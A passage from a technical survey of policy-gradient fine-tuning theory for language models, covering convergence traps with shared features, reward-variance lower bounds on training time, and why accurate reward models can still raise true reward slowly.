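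With values 2, 0 and 1, the policy can represent the right answer, but training may not reach it. The derivative is now $\pi_b\pi_m+\pi_b\pi_w-0.5\,\pi_m\pi_w$. When the best response is rare, the last term dominates, so learning to prefer the middle response to the worst lowers $\theta$ and makes the best response even rarer. Expected reward then approaches 0.5 and stays there. A tabular policy starting from the same probabilities would eventually learn to prefer the best response.

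Each additional prompt with its own feature of this kind doubles the number of points where training can end. With twenty such prompts there are $2^{20}$, about a million, and only one is best on every prompt. Chen, Gummadi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making* that expected reward can have exponentially many local optima in the worst case. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) extends this result to a single prompt, for softmax-linear policies that learn from logged data.

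### Bounds based on quality of fit

Agarwal and colleagues approached shared features through natural policy gradient. With a single prompt, its regression finds the vector $w$ for which $\phi_y^\top w$ best predicts the reward, and the update moves $\theta$ along $w$. Suppose the fitted reward $\hat r(y)$ is always within $\varepsilon$ of $r(y)$ for every response. Then, with $\delta$ again standing for the shortfall,

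$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(y^\star)=\hat r(y^\star)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\hat r]\;\ge\;\delta(t)-2\varepsilon.$$

As with tabular policies, this bounds the average shortfall up to time $t$, here by $\log(1/\pi_0(y^\star))/t+2\varepsilon$. Like this bound, the multi-step bounds combine a term that shrinks during training with the error of the fit.

Later work mostly improved the shrinking term. *Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Linear Function Approximation* (Cayci, He and Srikant, 2021) shows that adding an entropy bonus makes this term shrink exponentially, under some conditions on the features and on which states the policy visits. *Linear Convergence for Natural Policy Gradient with Log-linear Policy Parametrization* (Alfano and Rebeschini, 2022) shows that it also shrinks exponentially with step sizes that grow geometrically. The fitting error remains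 in both results.

These bounds can be very pessimistic. For the feature values 3, 1 and 0, for example, the least-squares fit is 1.05, 0.35 and 0, with a largest error of 0.15. The bound therefore allows a permanent shortfall of 0.3, but an update that follows this fit reaches the best response exponentially fast. The bounds also don't cover plain policy gradient, which does no regression. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether plain policy gradient always finds the best response when the fit is perfect.

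### Order instead of fit

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, first presented in 2023, that preserving the order of the rewards matters more than fitting their values. Suppose some direction $w$ gives scores $\phi_y^\top w$ that rank the responses exactly as their rewards do. Every pair of responses then contributes a positive term to the covariance between those scores and the rewards, whatever the sizes of the scores, so $w^\top\theta$ always increases.

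They stated different conditions for the two algorithms:

- **Plain softmax gradient** reaches the best response from any start if such a direction exists and each feature vector overlaps more with itself than with any other, $\phi_y^\top\phi_y>\phi_y^\top\phi_z$.
- **Natural policy gradient** reaches it from any start if and only if the least-squares fit ranks the best response strictly first. The order of the rest is irrelevant. The shortfall then shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the gap between the two highest fitted rewards.

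To show that the quality of fit can't settle the matter, they assigned the same four feature vectors in three different ways to four responses with rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6. The fit error here is the length of the error vector. The column with a free constant is an additional calculation.

| Features, from best to worst response | Fit error | Error with a free constant | Plain gradient reaches | Natural gradient reaches |
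|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,−2), (−1,0), (0,1), (2,0) | 14.2 | 0.32 | 9 | 9 |
| (0,−2), (0,1), (−1,0), (2,0) | 14.3 | 1.58 | 8 | 9 |
| (−1,0), (0,−2), (0,1), (2,0) | 14.6 | 0.63 | 9 | 8 |

In the first row, Mei, Dai and colleagues ran natural gradient for 85 steps and plain gradient for 8.5 million steps. Both runs started from a policy that made the best response about $10^{12}$ times less likely than the worst.

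The three fit errors are nearly equal only when the fit has no free constant, so their similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so a fair measure of fit should allow for one. With a free constant, the errors differ by a factor of five, and the plain gradient fails only where the fit is worst.

The example with a perfect fit is much more convincing. Three responses have rewards 4, 2 and −2 and features (0,−2), (−10,4) and (0,1). If $\theta=(a,b)$, their scores are $-2b$, $-10a+4b$ and $b$. Training starts with 99.99% of the probability on the middle response. Reinforcing that response against the worst one increases $b$, which lowers the best response's score and raises the worst one's. The best response therefore keeps becoming less likely and never recovers, so the answer to the open question is no.

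The result for natural gradient applies to an update that weights all responses equally in the regression, so it moves in the same direction at every step. The Fisher matrix weights responses by their current probabilities. The two versions agree for tabular policies but can disagree with shared features. For the feature values 2, 0 and 1, equal weighting gives fitted rewards of 0.8, 0 and 0.4, so the update finds the best response from any starting point. But with only one feature, the Fisher matrix is a single positive number. Dividing by it can't change the sign of the gradient, so the Fisher version fails from the same starting points as plain gradient. Equal weighting avoids this failure because it gives full weight to responses that the policy almost never gives.

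Equal weighting is also sensitive to constants added to every reward. Subtracting 7.5 from every reward in the third row of the table changes the fitted rewards to 0.9, 0.6, −0.3 and −1.8, and the update then succeeds.

### Corrected conditions, rates and learning rates

The stated condition for plain policy gradient is not sufficient. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports a counterexample found by the same researchers who had stated the condition. It has three responses with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 and features (0,−1), (0.6,0.6) and (1,0), respectively. Both of the earlier conditions hold, but training never reaches the best response from a sufficiently extreme starting point. If the middle response's features are changed to (−0.3,0.6), training succeeds from every starting point.

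To see what changed, write $\phi_\star$ for the best response's features. The gap between its score and that of response $k$ changes at the rate

$$\sum_{\{i,j\}}\pi(i)\,\pi(j)\,(r(i)-r(j))\,(\phi_i-\phi_j)^\top(\phi_\star-\phi_k).$$

Lin and colleagues require the inner product to be non-negative whenever $i$ has a higher reward than both $j$ and $k$, and strictly positive if $i$ is the best response or $j=k$. This means that learning to prefer $i$ to something worse must not hurt the best response relative to anything worse than $i$. In the counterexample, the product for the middle response against the worst is −0.2, and the change raises it to 0.7. If this condition and the ordering condition both hold and all rewards are distinct, exact-gradient training with a small enough step converges to the best response from any starting point. With a single feature, the ordering condition is enough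 for this convergence.

Plain policy gradient can find the best response even when no direction ranks the responses correctly. It did so in one simulation by Mei, Dai and colleagues, with six responses and two features, from the starting point they tried.

For exact gradients, Lin and colleagues allow any constant learning rate below

$$\frac{4}{9\,R_{\max}\,\lambda_{\max}(\Phi\Phi^\top)},$$

where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the rewards, $\Phi$ is the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. For feature values 3, 1 and 0 the limit is 0.044.

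Lin and colleagues also analyze training that samples one response per step. With a small enough learning rate $\eta$, the expected shortfall after $T$ steps is at most $2/(\eta\gamma\mu T)$, where $\gamma$ depends on the gaps between rewards and $\mu$ is small if the best response ever becomes rare during training. The permitted learning rate is tiny, about $6\times10^{-9}$ for the same three responses with rewards of size at most 1. At that rate, the bound guarantees an expected shortfall of at most 0.1 only after more than $10^{11}$ steps. As with the constant $c$ for tabular policies, nobody knows $\mu$ in advance, and Lin and colleagues warn that $1/\mu$ can be prohibitively large.

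A separate theorem shows that any constant learning rate, however large, leads to the best response with probability 1. The average shortfall eventually shrinks like $\ln T/T$, but the theorem doesn't bound how long training takes to reach that rate.

### Adding a KL penalty

None of these results includes a KL penalty, which can remove the traps when the fit is perfect. Suppose $r(y)=\phi_y^\top w$, and measure $\theta$ from the reference policy, so that $\pi_\theta(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\phi_y^\top\theta}$. The flow becomes

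$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=F(\theta)\,(w-\lambda\theta),$$

where $F$ is the Fisher matrix and $\lambda$ the penalty coefficient. Since $F$ has no negative eigenvalues, $\theta$ never moves further from the optimum $w/\lambda$. The parameters therefore stay bounded, every response keeps some probability, and the policy converges exponentially to the optimum of the penalised objective. The speed depends on $\lambda$ times the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $F$, which is minute when the policy is nearly deterministic, so escaping a former trap can still take very long.

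*Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) proves exponential convergence for multi-step problems, where the target $w$ changes with the policy. The proof requires that the features can represent the values of every policy, up to a constant in each state, and that the KL divergence grows without limit as the parameters grow. The KL divergence can grow this way with continuous actions but not with finitely many responses. For example, moving all probability to a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time produces a KL divergence of only $\log 100\approx4.6$.

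### What is missing for language models

The ordering condition becomes very hard to satisfy as the number of responses grows. With two features, turning $w$ through a full circle swaps each pair of responses twice, so ten responses can appear in at most 90 of their 3,628,800 possible orders. A language model has thousands of features but may have $10^{470}$ responses, and the theorems require the features to rank all of them correctly, including nonsensical ones. Lin and colleagues' other condition involves triples of responses, so nobody could check it exhaustively either. The theorems also assume distinct rewards, whereas a pass-or-fail checker gives only two values. Lin and colleagues expect their results to hold without this assumption but don't prove it.

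Their theorems also cover only one prompt. Suppose two equally common prompts share one feature. On the first prompt, the feature is 1 for the better response and 0 for the worse one, and on the second prompt these values are swapped. Expected reward is then $\tfrac12\sigma(\theta)+\tfrac12\sigma(-\theta)=\tfrac12$ for every $\theta$, so training can't improve it, although either prompt alone would be easy to learn. If one direction ranks the responses correctly on every prompt, $\theta$ still moves steadily along it, but this doesn't rule out a trap like the one in the counterexample.

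Token-by-token generation with scores that are linear at each token raises a further difficulty, because token values depend on the current policy and so the order that the features must match changes during training. Mei, Dai and colleagues suggest that matching the order of values under the best policy may be enough near that policy, but they have no proof for an arbitrary starting point.

All of this assumes fixed features. Fine-tuning a whole transformer changes the features and therefore the overlaps between responses, so the conditions could hold for the base model and fail later in training. Huang and colleagues' guarantees for softmax-linear policies depend on the base model and have the same limitation.

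## Reward variance and the minimum time to improve

For general autoregressive policies, it is easier to prove a speed limit than a guarantee of success. A speed limit is a time before which the policy can't have improved by a given amount. The limit depends on reward variance. For a prompt $x$ with average reward $\bar r(x)$, this is

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

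The second form is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent responses. Reward variance is therefore high when the policy's likely responses earn very different rewards. If a response earns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, $V=p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and about 0.001 when $p=0.001$. Rewards between −1 and 1 have a variance of at most 1. Reward variance is distinct from the noise in gradient estimates and matters even when gradients are exact.

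Reward variance is low when the policy gives almost the same response every time, and earlier work had already shown that softmax gradients vanish in that case. Language models rarely behave like this, but reward variance is also low when a model gives many different responses that all earn about the same reward. For example, a model that should answer a question about a story might instead continue the story, writing a different continuation each time and always scoring near zero.

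### Low variance and small gradients

For a tabular policy the connection is immediate. The gradient has entries $\pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)$, and their absolute values add up to the average distance between a reward and the mean, which can't exceed the standard deviation. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound for every general autoregressive policy. With responses of $L$ tokens and rewards between −1 and 1,

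$$\|\nabla_\theta\,\bar r(x)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,J\,V(x)^{1/3}.$$

Here $J$ is the largest norm of the Jacobian of $f_\theta$ over all partial responses. It measures how much the network's token scores can change per unit change in the parameters. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so a policy can have a tiny gradient whether its responses are uniformly good, mediocre or terrible.

The proof first considers responses whose reward differs from the mean by more than a threshold $c$. By Chebyshev's inequality, these have a total probability of at most $V/c^2$. The gradient of one response's log-probability has length at most $2LJ$, because each of the $L$ tokens contributes at most $2J$. Since rewards differ from the mean by at most 2, these responses add at most $4LJV/c^2$ to the gradient of the expected reward. The proof then replaces their rewards with the mean. Every reward is now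 within $c$ of the mean, so choosing one token rather than another can't change the expected reward by much, and the rest of the gradient has length at most $2LJc$. Setting $c=V^{1/3}$ bounds the length of the whole gradient by $6LJV^{1/3}$.

A shorter argument gives a stronger bound. Since $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero, one can subtract the mean reward inside the policy gradient and then bound the length of each term:

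$$\|\nabla_\theta\,\bar r(x)\| \;\le\; 2LJ\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big|r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big| \;\le\; 2LJ\,\sqrt{V(x)}.$$

At $V=0.001$ this is $0.063\,LJ$, about a tenth of the original bound. For a pass-or-fail reward, the middle expression is even smaller, because the average distance from the mean is $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance.

PPO has the same problem. At the start of each batch, its gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient. Razin and colleagues show that the two then differ by at most a multiple of the distance between the current policy and the policy that generated the batch, and PPO keeps that distance small. Imitation usually avoids the problem, as in the two-response example.

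### Experiments on older models

Razin and colleagues looked for low reward variance in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They trained GPT-2 and T5-base, two language models from 2019, with PPO and estimated each prompt's reward variance from ten responses. Three datasets had many prompts with almost no variance and a low average reward: NarrativeQA (answering questions about a text), ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and CommonGen (a test of common-sense writing). The base models often continued the prompt instead of doing the task.

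If low reward variance slows training, PPO should change the average reward least on low-variance prompts. The table gives the correlation between the initial standard deviation of the reward and the size of the change in average reward across training prompts. IMDB is a dataset of film reviews.

| Training method | NarrativeQA | ToTTo | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

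On the first two datasets, supervised fine-tuning (training on reference answers) raised rewards almost regardless of a prompt's initial reward variance. On IMDB, most low-variance prompts already had high rewards, so neither PPO nor supervised fine-tuning had much room to improve them. PPO also did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on datasets with more low-variance prompts.

Poor gradient estimates could also explain these correlations, because a policy that rarely samples good responses has few of them to estimate the gradient from. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks, which have few enough possible answers to compute exact gradients. They trained a small fully connected network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, a ResNet18 on the photographs of CIFAR10 and a small BERT model on STS-B, a dataset of sentence pairs rated for similarity. They first trained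 each model to spread its probability over several randomly chosen labels per example. They then gave one label a reward of 1 and all others −1, and for some examples the label with reward 1 was one to which the model had learned to give low probability.

With exact gradients, policy gradient still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. Policy gradient also failed when the initial average reward was 0.5 instead of close to −1. This is good evidence that sampling isn't the only problem, although it comes from classifiers that give one-step answers.

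They also proved that, for a linear classifier with orthonormal inputs, policy gradient needs time at least proportional to $1/V$, while supervised training needs time at most proportional to $\log(1/V)$. With one input, two labels and an initial 0.1% chance of the right label, their formulas give 253 time units for policy gradient and about 4 for supervised training to raise that chance to 50%.

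The usual remedies didn't help on NarrativeQA. PPO's average training reward was 0.10 with default settings, and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.04 with learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher. Higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses also lowered the reward. A higher learning rate increases every prompt's contribution to the update, so the contribution of low-variance prompts remains negligible compared with that of the others. The Adam optimiser has the same limitation because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch.

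A supervised phase before PPO raised the final reward to 0.54. With only 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the supervised steps, PPO still reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full phase. PPO itself raised the reward roughly 5 to 18 times as much after a supervised phase as without one. The supervised phase greatly reduced the number of low-variance prompts, which fits the explanation. But it also taught the model what kind of answer to give, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

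The GRUE results are mainly of historical interest because the models were small, none of the rewards came from human feedback, and developers now normally teach a model to follow instructions before they use policy gradient. But later experiments found the same connection between variance and speed. Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-2.8B against several reward models. After one pass through the prompts, the rise in training reward had a correlation of 0.98 with the initial reward variance. Low variance also remains a problem on prompts that are too hard for the current model. If every sampled response fails, the rewards are all equal, RLOO and GRPO subtract that same value from each, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

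### From a small gradient to a minimum time

A small gradient at the start doesn't by itself prove that training will be slow, because the objective could become steep a tiny distance away, where a small first step would lead to rapid progress. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues rule out this possibility.

Choose any prompt, whether or not it is in the training set, and any reward function with values between −1 and 1. Let $t_\gamma$ be the first time at which the expected value of that reward on that prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Training follows gradient flow on the learned reward, with KL coefficient $\lambda$. Then

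$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\min\{\,1-e^{-\gamma/9},\;1-e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\}}{8\,L^2J^2}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{\bar V_0^{\,1/3}},$$

where $\bar V_0$ is the variance of the learned reward under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. If $\lambda=0$, the second term in the minimum is 1. The bound covers the true reward as well as the learned one, but only the variance of the learned reward enters it. A reward model that hardly distinguishes between the policy's responses therefore delays improvement by every measure.

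The proof has to control how quickly the gradient can grow:

1. The gradient bound extends to rewards that include the KL penalty. As long as these adjusted rewards stay between −8 and 8, the parameters move at a speed of at most $12LJ\bar V^{1/3}$, where $\bar V$ is the current average variance of the adjusted rewards. It equals $\bar V_0$ at the start, when the penalty is zero.
2. Moving the parameters by a small distance $d$ changes the log-probability of any response by at most $2LJd$. The variance can therefore grow only slowly while the parameters move slowly, and $d\bar V/dt \le 24L^2J^2\,\bar V^{4/3}$. The KL penalty adds only a term that slows this growth.
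3. Solving this inequality gives $\bar V(t)\le \bar V_0/(1-t/T)^3$ for $t<T$, where $T = 1/(8L^2J^2\bar V_0^{1/3})$. Up to time $T/2$, for instance, the variance can grow at most eightfold.
4. Adding up the movement shows that by time $t$ the parameters have travelled at most $\frac{3}{2LJ}\ln\frac{1}{1-t/T}$.
5. Any expected reward changes by at most $6LJ$ per unit of distance, so its total change is at most $9\ln\frac{1}{1-t/T}$. Requiring a change of $\gamma$ and solving for $t$ gives the theorem.

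In step 2, the variance limits its own growth, so a flat region of the objective cannot abruptly become steep. Razin and colleagues describe this as the higher derivatives of the objective vanishing along with the gradient. The theorem applies to any reward function because of the last step. If the parameters have hardly moved, no expected reward can have changed much in either direction, so low variance also delays any harm from a flawed reward model.

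$\lambda$ enters the bound through a separate argument, which shows that the adjusted rewards stay between −8 and 8 for long enough. The KL term in the bound is irrelevant in practice, because it matters only if $\lambda$ exceeds $21/\gamma$, which is at least 10.5 since $\gamma$ is at most 2. With a penalty that strong, the optimal policy would change the odds between any two responses by at most about 21%.

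The factor $L^2$ weakens the bound for long responses. Doubling the length divides the guaranteed minimum time by four, but this doesn't mean that long responses are quicker to learn. The Jacobian is a more serious concern because its norm, which is always 1 for a tabular policy, can change for a neural network. $J$ is the largest value of this norm over all prompts, partial responses and times up to $t_\gamma$, so if the norm grew greatly during training, the theorem would allow fast progress despite low initial variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that the strong correlation in their experiments shows it doesn't happen in practice. The correlation supports their argument for the short runs they tried, but they don't bound the growth of the Jacobian.

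A stronger result holds for tabular policies. The minimum time is $2n(1-e^{-\gamma/2})/\sqrt{V_0(x)}$ for $n$ training prompts, so it scales with the variance to the power −1/2. Only the variance on prompt $x$ matters, because tabular policies share no parameters between prompts. In a network, training on other prompts can improve a prompt with zero variance, so the general theorem has to use the average variance across prompts.

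The better exponent doesn't require a tabular policy. Using the shorter gradient bound in the same proof gives

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{1-e^{-\gamma/2}}{2L^2J^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\bar V_0^{\,1/2}}$$

for every general autoregressive policy. The KL coefficient disappears, because the shorter bound doesn't need the adjusted rewards to stay within a fixed range.

### How loose the bound is

Suppose a tabular policy gives a correct response with probability 0.001, and that correct and incorrect responses earn 1 and 0. The variance is about 0.001, and $0.001^{-1/3}$ is only 10. The exact two-response solution takes 506 time units to reach a probability of one half. With $L=J=1$, the different lower bounds for this problem are:

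| Result | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| Theorem for general autoregressive policies, exponent −1/3 | 0.07 |
| Same proof with the shorter gradient bound, exponent −1/2 | 3.5 |
| Theorem for tabular policies, exponent −1/2 | 14 |
| Bound for pass-or-fail rewards, derived below | 62 |
| Exact time | 506 |

The published theorem is correct, but its lower bound on training time is about 7,500 times smaller than the exact time. If the correct response becomes ten times rarer, the exact time grows about tenfold, but the bound grows only by a factor of 2.15.

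Much of the gap closes when the reward has only two values. With a single prompt and no KL penalty, the success probability $p$ rises at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. The average distance from the mean is $2p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \le \big(4LJ\,p(1-p)\big)^2 \le 16L^2J^2p^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{1}{16L^2J^2}\left(\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{p(t)}\right).$$

This holds for transformers as well as tabular policies. Up to the factor $L^2J^2$, a response ten times rarer takes at least about ten times as long to learn. For rare successes, the minimum time therefore grows like $1/V_0$, as it does in the 2023 result for linear classifiers.

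No bound that depends only on variance can have this exponent for all rewards. Suppose a tabular policy gives two responses equally often, and the learned reward separates them by only 0.063. The variance is again 0.001. Raising the better response from 50% to 75% takes 38 time units, whereas a response that starts at 0.1% with a reward gap of 1 takes 504 to gain the same 25 percentage points. Halving the 0.063 gap doubles the 38 units and divides the variance by four, so time is proportional to $V_0^{-1/2}$ in this example. At the same low variance, improvement is therefore slower when success is rare than when common responses differ slightly in reward.

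### High variance without fast progress

The theorem rules out fast progress when reward variance is low, but it doesn't guarantee any progress when variance is high. Training makes no progress on the two prompts that push a shared feature in opposite directions, even though each prompt has a variance of 0.25 when rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely, the highest possible for those rewards.

High reward variance doesn't always help, even on a single prompt. *MMR1* (2025), on training models to reason about images and text, favours prompts with high reward variance and presents a "Variance–Progress Theorem", according to which the expected improvement from a REINFORCE step is at least proportional to the variance. This bound can't hold for every policy. The softmax-linear policy with feature values 1, 3 and 0 for the best, middle and worst responses stops at a mixture of all three, where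 the reward variance is 0.08 but the gradient is exactly zero. High variance also makes sampled gradients more scattered, which doesn't itself improve the policy. Avoiding prompts with almost no variance is still reasonable, since the gradient bound shows that they contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to the rewards to raise their variance. It includes the noise variance in the bound with exponent −1/3, which lowers the minimum time, and reports fewer vanishing gradients in training. But a lower minimum doesn't make training faster. If the noise is independent of the response and drawn anew for each sample, it has the same average for every response, so it doesn't change the exact gradient. Any benefit must then come from how the algorithm handles sampled rewards, which the theorem doesn't describe.

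Reward variance can also start high and then collapse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) studies a best response with reward 1, a mediocre one with reward 0.8 and bad ones with reward −1. It compares training on these rewards with training on a version that also gives the mediocre response −1. If the best response is rare enough at the start, training on the original rewards takes longer to get close to the best possible reward, and the difference can be arbitrarily large. The proof covers softmax-linear policies with orthonormal features, which behave like tabular policies.

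In an example with one bad response, the best, mediocre and bad responses start with probabilities of 0.1%, 10% and 89.9%. The initial reward variance is about 0.30 with the original rewards and about 0.004 with the altered ones. By an approximate calculation, the best response reaches a probability of 50% after roughly 300 time units with the altered rewards and after more than half a million with the original ones. The original rewards produce faster progress at first, raising the average reward from −0.82 to above 0.7 within a few dozen time units. By then the policy gives the mediocre response almost every time, so the variance is close to zero and a long plateau begins.

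## Accurate reward models that raise true reward slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward does. Write $r$ for the learned reward and $g$ for the true one. For a given prompt and a given distribution over pairs of responses, Razin and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{acc}(r)=\Pr_{\{y,y'\}}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(g(y)-g(y')\big)\Big].$$

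Accuracy depends on which pairs it is measured on. On-policy accuracy uses pairs that the policy generated, and off-policy accuracy uses pairs from other sources, as public benchmarks do. A reward model can do well on one and poorly on the other.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while reward variance depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. Learned rewards of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 are perfectly accurate but have a variance of only 0.00007. Learned rewards of −1, 0 and 1 rank every pair wrong and have a variance of 0.67. Multiplying the accurate rewards by 100 would raise their variance to 0.67 too. But if the reward model also gave 1 to an even better response that the policy almost never produces, stretching the rewards to fill the range from −1 to 1 would at most double the gaps between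 the three common responses.

### How the true reward changes

Take a tabular policy with one prompt and no KL penalty. Training moves the score of response $y$ at the rate $\pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)$. By the same gradient formula, now applied to $g$, each unit of that movement changes the expected true reward $\bar g$ by $\pi(y)(g(y)-\bar g)$. Multiplying the two and adding over responses gives

$$\frac{d\bar g}{dt}=\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\big(g(y)-\bar g\big).$$

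A response pushes the true reward up if it is above average on both rewards or below average on both, and down if it is above average on one and below on the other. Because the formula squares the probabilities, a response that is ten times as common counts a hundred times as much.

The true reward stalls if the learned reward hardly varies across the common responses. It also stalls if the common responses are all of the same quality, because favoring some over others then helps little. Even when both rewards vary a lot, positive and negative terms in their covariance can cancel, for example when the learned reward tracks something unrelated to quality. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the rate at which the true reward rises never exceeds the product of the two rewards' standard deviations.

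A perfectly accurate reward model can make the true reward fall, because accuracy depends on how responses compare with each other, while the formula depends on how each response compares with an average. Suppose a policy gives one stock answer with probability 50%, and each of 100 good responses and 100 bad ones with probability 0.25%.

| | Total probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
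| Good responses | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Stock answer | 50% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Bad responses | 25% | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards rank all the responses identically. But the average learned reward is 0.7 and the average true reward is 0.3, so the stock answer's learned reward is 0.2 above average and its true reward is 0.2 below average. It contributes $0.25\times0.2\times(-0.2)=-0.01$. The other 200 responses together contribute only 0.0003, because each is rare. The true reward falls from 0.30 to about 0.14 within 33 time units and then stays near 0.1 for an extremely long time.

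Natural policy gradient doesn't have this problem. It removes one factor of $\pi(y)$, and the rate becomes the covariance of the two rewards,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r,g)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))(g(y)-g(y'))\big].$$

Every pair that the reward model ranks correctly adds a positive amount to this average, so if it ranks all pairs correctly, the true reward can't fall. Accuracy is therefore a more natural measure for this algorithm, which nobody runs exactly on large models, than for the one developers use.

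An inaccurate reward model can make the true reward rise quickly and fall much later. Let the two rewards agree except on one rare response:

| | Starting probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent response | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Exploit | 1% | 0.2 | 1 |
| Poor response | 79% | 0 | 0 |

The average true reward starts at 0.16, so even the exploit is above average and its term is positive. Within about 15 time units, the policy mostly gives the decent response and the average true reward passes 0.7. The exploit's true reward is now far below average, but the exploit is so rare that it has almost no effect. It takes several thousand time units to overtake the decent response, and the average true reward then falls to 0.2.

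For a neural network, $d\bar g/dt$ is the inner product of the gradients of the two expected rewards. Reinforcing one response also changes the probability of others, so the sum runs over pairs of responses, and we can no longer isolate the effect of each response.

### Perfect accuracy with slow progress

Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy places almost no limit on speed. Choose any starting policy and any desired rise $\gamma$ in the true reward of one prompt. Let $y^+$ be a response whose true reward is more than $\gamma$ above the starting average, and let $p_0$ be its starting probability. For any $T\ge1$ there are two reward models with the following properties:

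- One ranks every pair correctly, but the true reward needs at least $2n(1-e^{-\gamma/2})\,T$ time units to rise by $\gamma$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts.
- The other ranks at most a fraction $2/|\mathcal Y|$ of all pairs correctly, where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible responses, but the true reward rises by $\gamma$ in a time of order $n/p_0$.

With 1,000 possible responses, the faster reward model can be wrong on 99.8% of pairs. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracies and any distribution over pairs, so the slower model can be more accurate than the faster one, less accurate, or equally accurate.

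The accurate reward model in the proof puts all its rewards between 0 and $1/T$, in the right order. The variance of its rewards is therefore at most $1/T^2$, and the minimum time for tabular policies then implies that true reward rises slowly. The inaccurate reward model gives $y^+$ a reward of 1 and every other response a reward less than $p_0$, with those other responses in the wrong order, so it ranks only the pairs that include $y^+$ correctly.

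The lower bound on the time needed to raise true reward shows only that the first reward model is slow. Proving that the second is faster also requires an upper bound on the time it needs. Nobody has a general upper bound for neural networks, so Razin and colleagues prove the comparison only for tabular policies.

Without a KL penalty, the upper bound has a short proof. The average learned reward starts above $p_0$ and never falls, so every response except $y^+$ has a negative advantage throughout training. Only the score of $y^+$ rises, and its probability $p$ satisfies

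$$\frac{dp}{dt}\ge(1-p_0)\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Apart from constants, this is the equation for two responses. The true reward has risen by $\gamma$ at the latest when $p$ reaches

$$\rho=\frac{\bar g_0+\gamma+1}{g(y^+)+1},$$

where $\bar g_0$ is the starting average. At that point the gain is large enough even if every other response has the worst possible true reward, −1.

For example, suppose the average true reward starts at 0, the target is a rise of 0.5, and the policy gives a response with true reward 1 a tenth of the time. Then $\rho=0.75$, and integrating the inequality guarantees that the policy reaches the target within about 20 time units. With a perfectly accurate reward model whose rewards all lie within a range of 0.02, it takes at least 22. The published upper bound is about 8,900 time units rather than 20, because its proof is looser and also allows a KL penalty. But with $10^{470}$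 possible responses, the penalty coefficient in this example could be at most about $2\times10^{-8}$, whereas Razin and colleagues use 0.05 in their experiments. The guarantee of speed therefore applies, in effect, only to training without a penalty.

Rescaling tiny rewards would not always fix the slow reward model. Razin and colleagues note that the construction can also give a high reward to a response that the policy almost never produces, and rescaling doesn't remove that obstacle, as in the example with three common responses. Still, the theorem proves only that bad cases exist, so we can conclude little from it about typical reward models.

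Best-of-$N$ sampling doesn't have this problem, because the sizes of the gaps between rewards don't affect which response has the highest reward. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. A reward model can therefore be excellent for choosing among samples but poor for training.

### Different reward models for different policies

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so which reward model works better can depend on the starting policy. To prove this, Razin and colleagues take two good responses, $a$ and $b$. One reward model gives 1 to $a$ and −1 to everything else, and the other does the same for $b$. Suppose the starting policy gives $a$ with probability at least a constant $c$ and $b$ with probability at most $1/T^2$. Training on the reward for $a$ then raises the true reward within a time that doesn't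 depend on $T$. Training on the reward for $b$ takes time at least proportional to $T$, because the variance of that reward is at most $8/T^2$. If the starting policy instead gives $b$ often and $a$ rarely, the reward for $b$ is the faster one.

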